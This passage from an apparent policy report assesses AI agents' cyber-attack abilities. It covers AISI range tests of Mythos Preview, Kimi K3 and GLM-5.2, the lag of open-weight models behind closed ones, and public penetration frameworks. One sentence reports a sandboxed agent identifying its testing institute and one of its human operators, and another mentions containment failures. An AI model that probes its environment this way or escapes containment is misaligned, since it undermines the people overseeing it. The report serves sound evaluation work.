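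The attacker can also improve those odds by choosing victims. A range has a fixed difficulty, whereas someone who wants money can scan thousands of companies and attack the ones that haven't installed updates. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign did this by abandoning victims that were harder to break into. The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which isn't quite true if the agent has a weakness that affects every attempt, but the attacker still has the basic advantage.

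AISI's test limits may also hide some of what models can do. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger token budget. An attacker might also get better results with a stronger scaffold than AISI's plain one, although only the best of the public frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested would offer that advantage.

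Evaluations also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions to 6 between two versions with the same name. A government that relied on the April result would have had an outdated estimate by May, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model.

### Why evaluations may overstate it

The lack of defenders is the most serious reason for doubt. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study using open cyber ranges, supports this caution. Its agents completed a fair share of the attacks, but they often missed hidden ways in and failed at chains of steps after the first break-in. When the ranges included defenses, the agents also triggered honeypots (decoys that alert defenders) and left warning signs.

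Even a weak real network may be harder to attack than a range in one respect, because a company's minor faults may not connect to anything valuable. For example, the autonomous agent that Unit 42 studied found vulnerable programs, but none had the settings its attack required. In "The Last Ones", AISI's designers included a complete route to the database, so an agent that keeps looking can eventually find it.

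Feedback also makes the tests easier. AISI's agent learns whether it has completed the task, so it can keep working if it wrongly concluded that it had finished. A criminal's agent usually gets no such message, although its operator can often provide one by checking a wallet or testing a stolen password. Feedback therefore gives AISI's agent the greatest advantage over criminals' agents that run unsupervised.

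Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an argument that Anthropic exaggerated what its Mythos models could do, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but both models might still be capable of serious attacks.

Tests on a range without defenders are most likely to overstate an attacker's chances against a particular, well-protected target, such as a bank whose security team watches its network all night. They are less likely to overstate them against the many organisations that wouldn't notice an intruder, like the Indian ones in CERT-In's October advisory. For a criminal who doesn't care which organisation pays, such a range may be a fairly realistic model of the easiest victims.

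### How far behind the open-weight models are

Evaluators often report on the best closed models, while the attackers whose records investigators have recovered mostly used cheaper ones. AISI's July study estimates how much this matters, finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

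The two ends of the range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it relies on few cyber ranges. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

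DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range, where it finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that hadn't been at the frontier. AISI's estimate is for the best open-weight models, but many attackers use weaker ones, such as DeepSeek's Flash models. Those attackers probably lag by more than seven months on a complex network, though AISI's study has no score for the Flash models to confirm this.

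A model a few months behind the frontier can be much less capable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. If the same trend applied to open-weight models, a model four months behind the frontier could handle tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model could, and one seven months behind could handle tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than the trend, so the same lag behind them would have meant a larger gap in ability.

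Open-weight models seem closer to the strongest models when judged by Kimi K3's best run than by its average. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, a model five months older. UK AISI and CAISI also tested whether models could use 41 known flaws in a web browser's software to take full control of the program. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases on average.

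The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar ability without the safeguards. It doesn't protect anyone from models that are already available, or from attackers who get past a commercial model's safeguards. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements of April 2026 on the same schedule.

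### Whether evaluators test the public frameworks

AISI reports no runs of ARTEX, HexStrike AI, Villager or CyberStrikeAI in its evaluations on "The Last Ones". In April 2026 it put OpenClaw, a general open-source agent, in an isolated environment to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. According to AISI, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

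Academic researchers have done more testing. Singer and colleagues ran PentestGPT and CAI on ten of their networks, and neither obtained a critical file or gained access to a critical machine. PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands. In one run, CAI found the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. Both frameworks were older versions running on older models. PentestGPT used GPT-4o, with a person typing its commands, and CAI used Claude Sonnet 4 in the run described here.

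An institute has sensible reasons to use its own scaffold. A public framework can change every week, which would make it hard to tell whether a higher score came from the model or from new code. Its licence or default settings may also be unsuitable for a government network. Containment is also difficult, as AISI learned in July with its own agent and the researcher in the WorkOS case learned with ARTEX.

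No existing test has settled whether a model performs better in a penetration-testing framework than in an evaluator's plain scaffold. AISI could test this by running one open-weight model on "The Last Ones" in its plain scaffold and again in a fixed version of ARTEX, with the same 100-million-token limit and no internet access. Ten attempts with each would reveal only a large difference, so AISI would need more. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at about $1.19 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost only about $119 in model fees.
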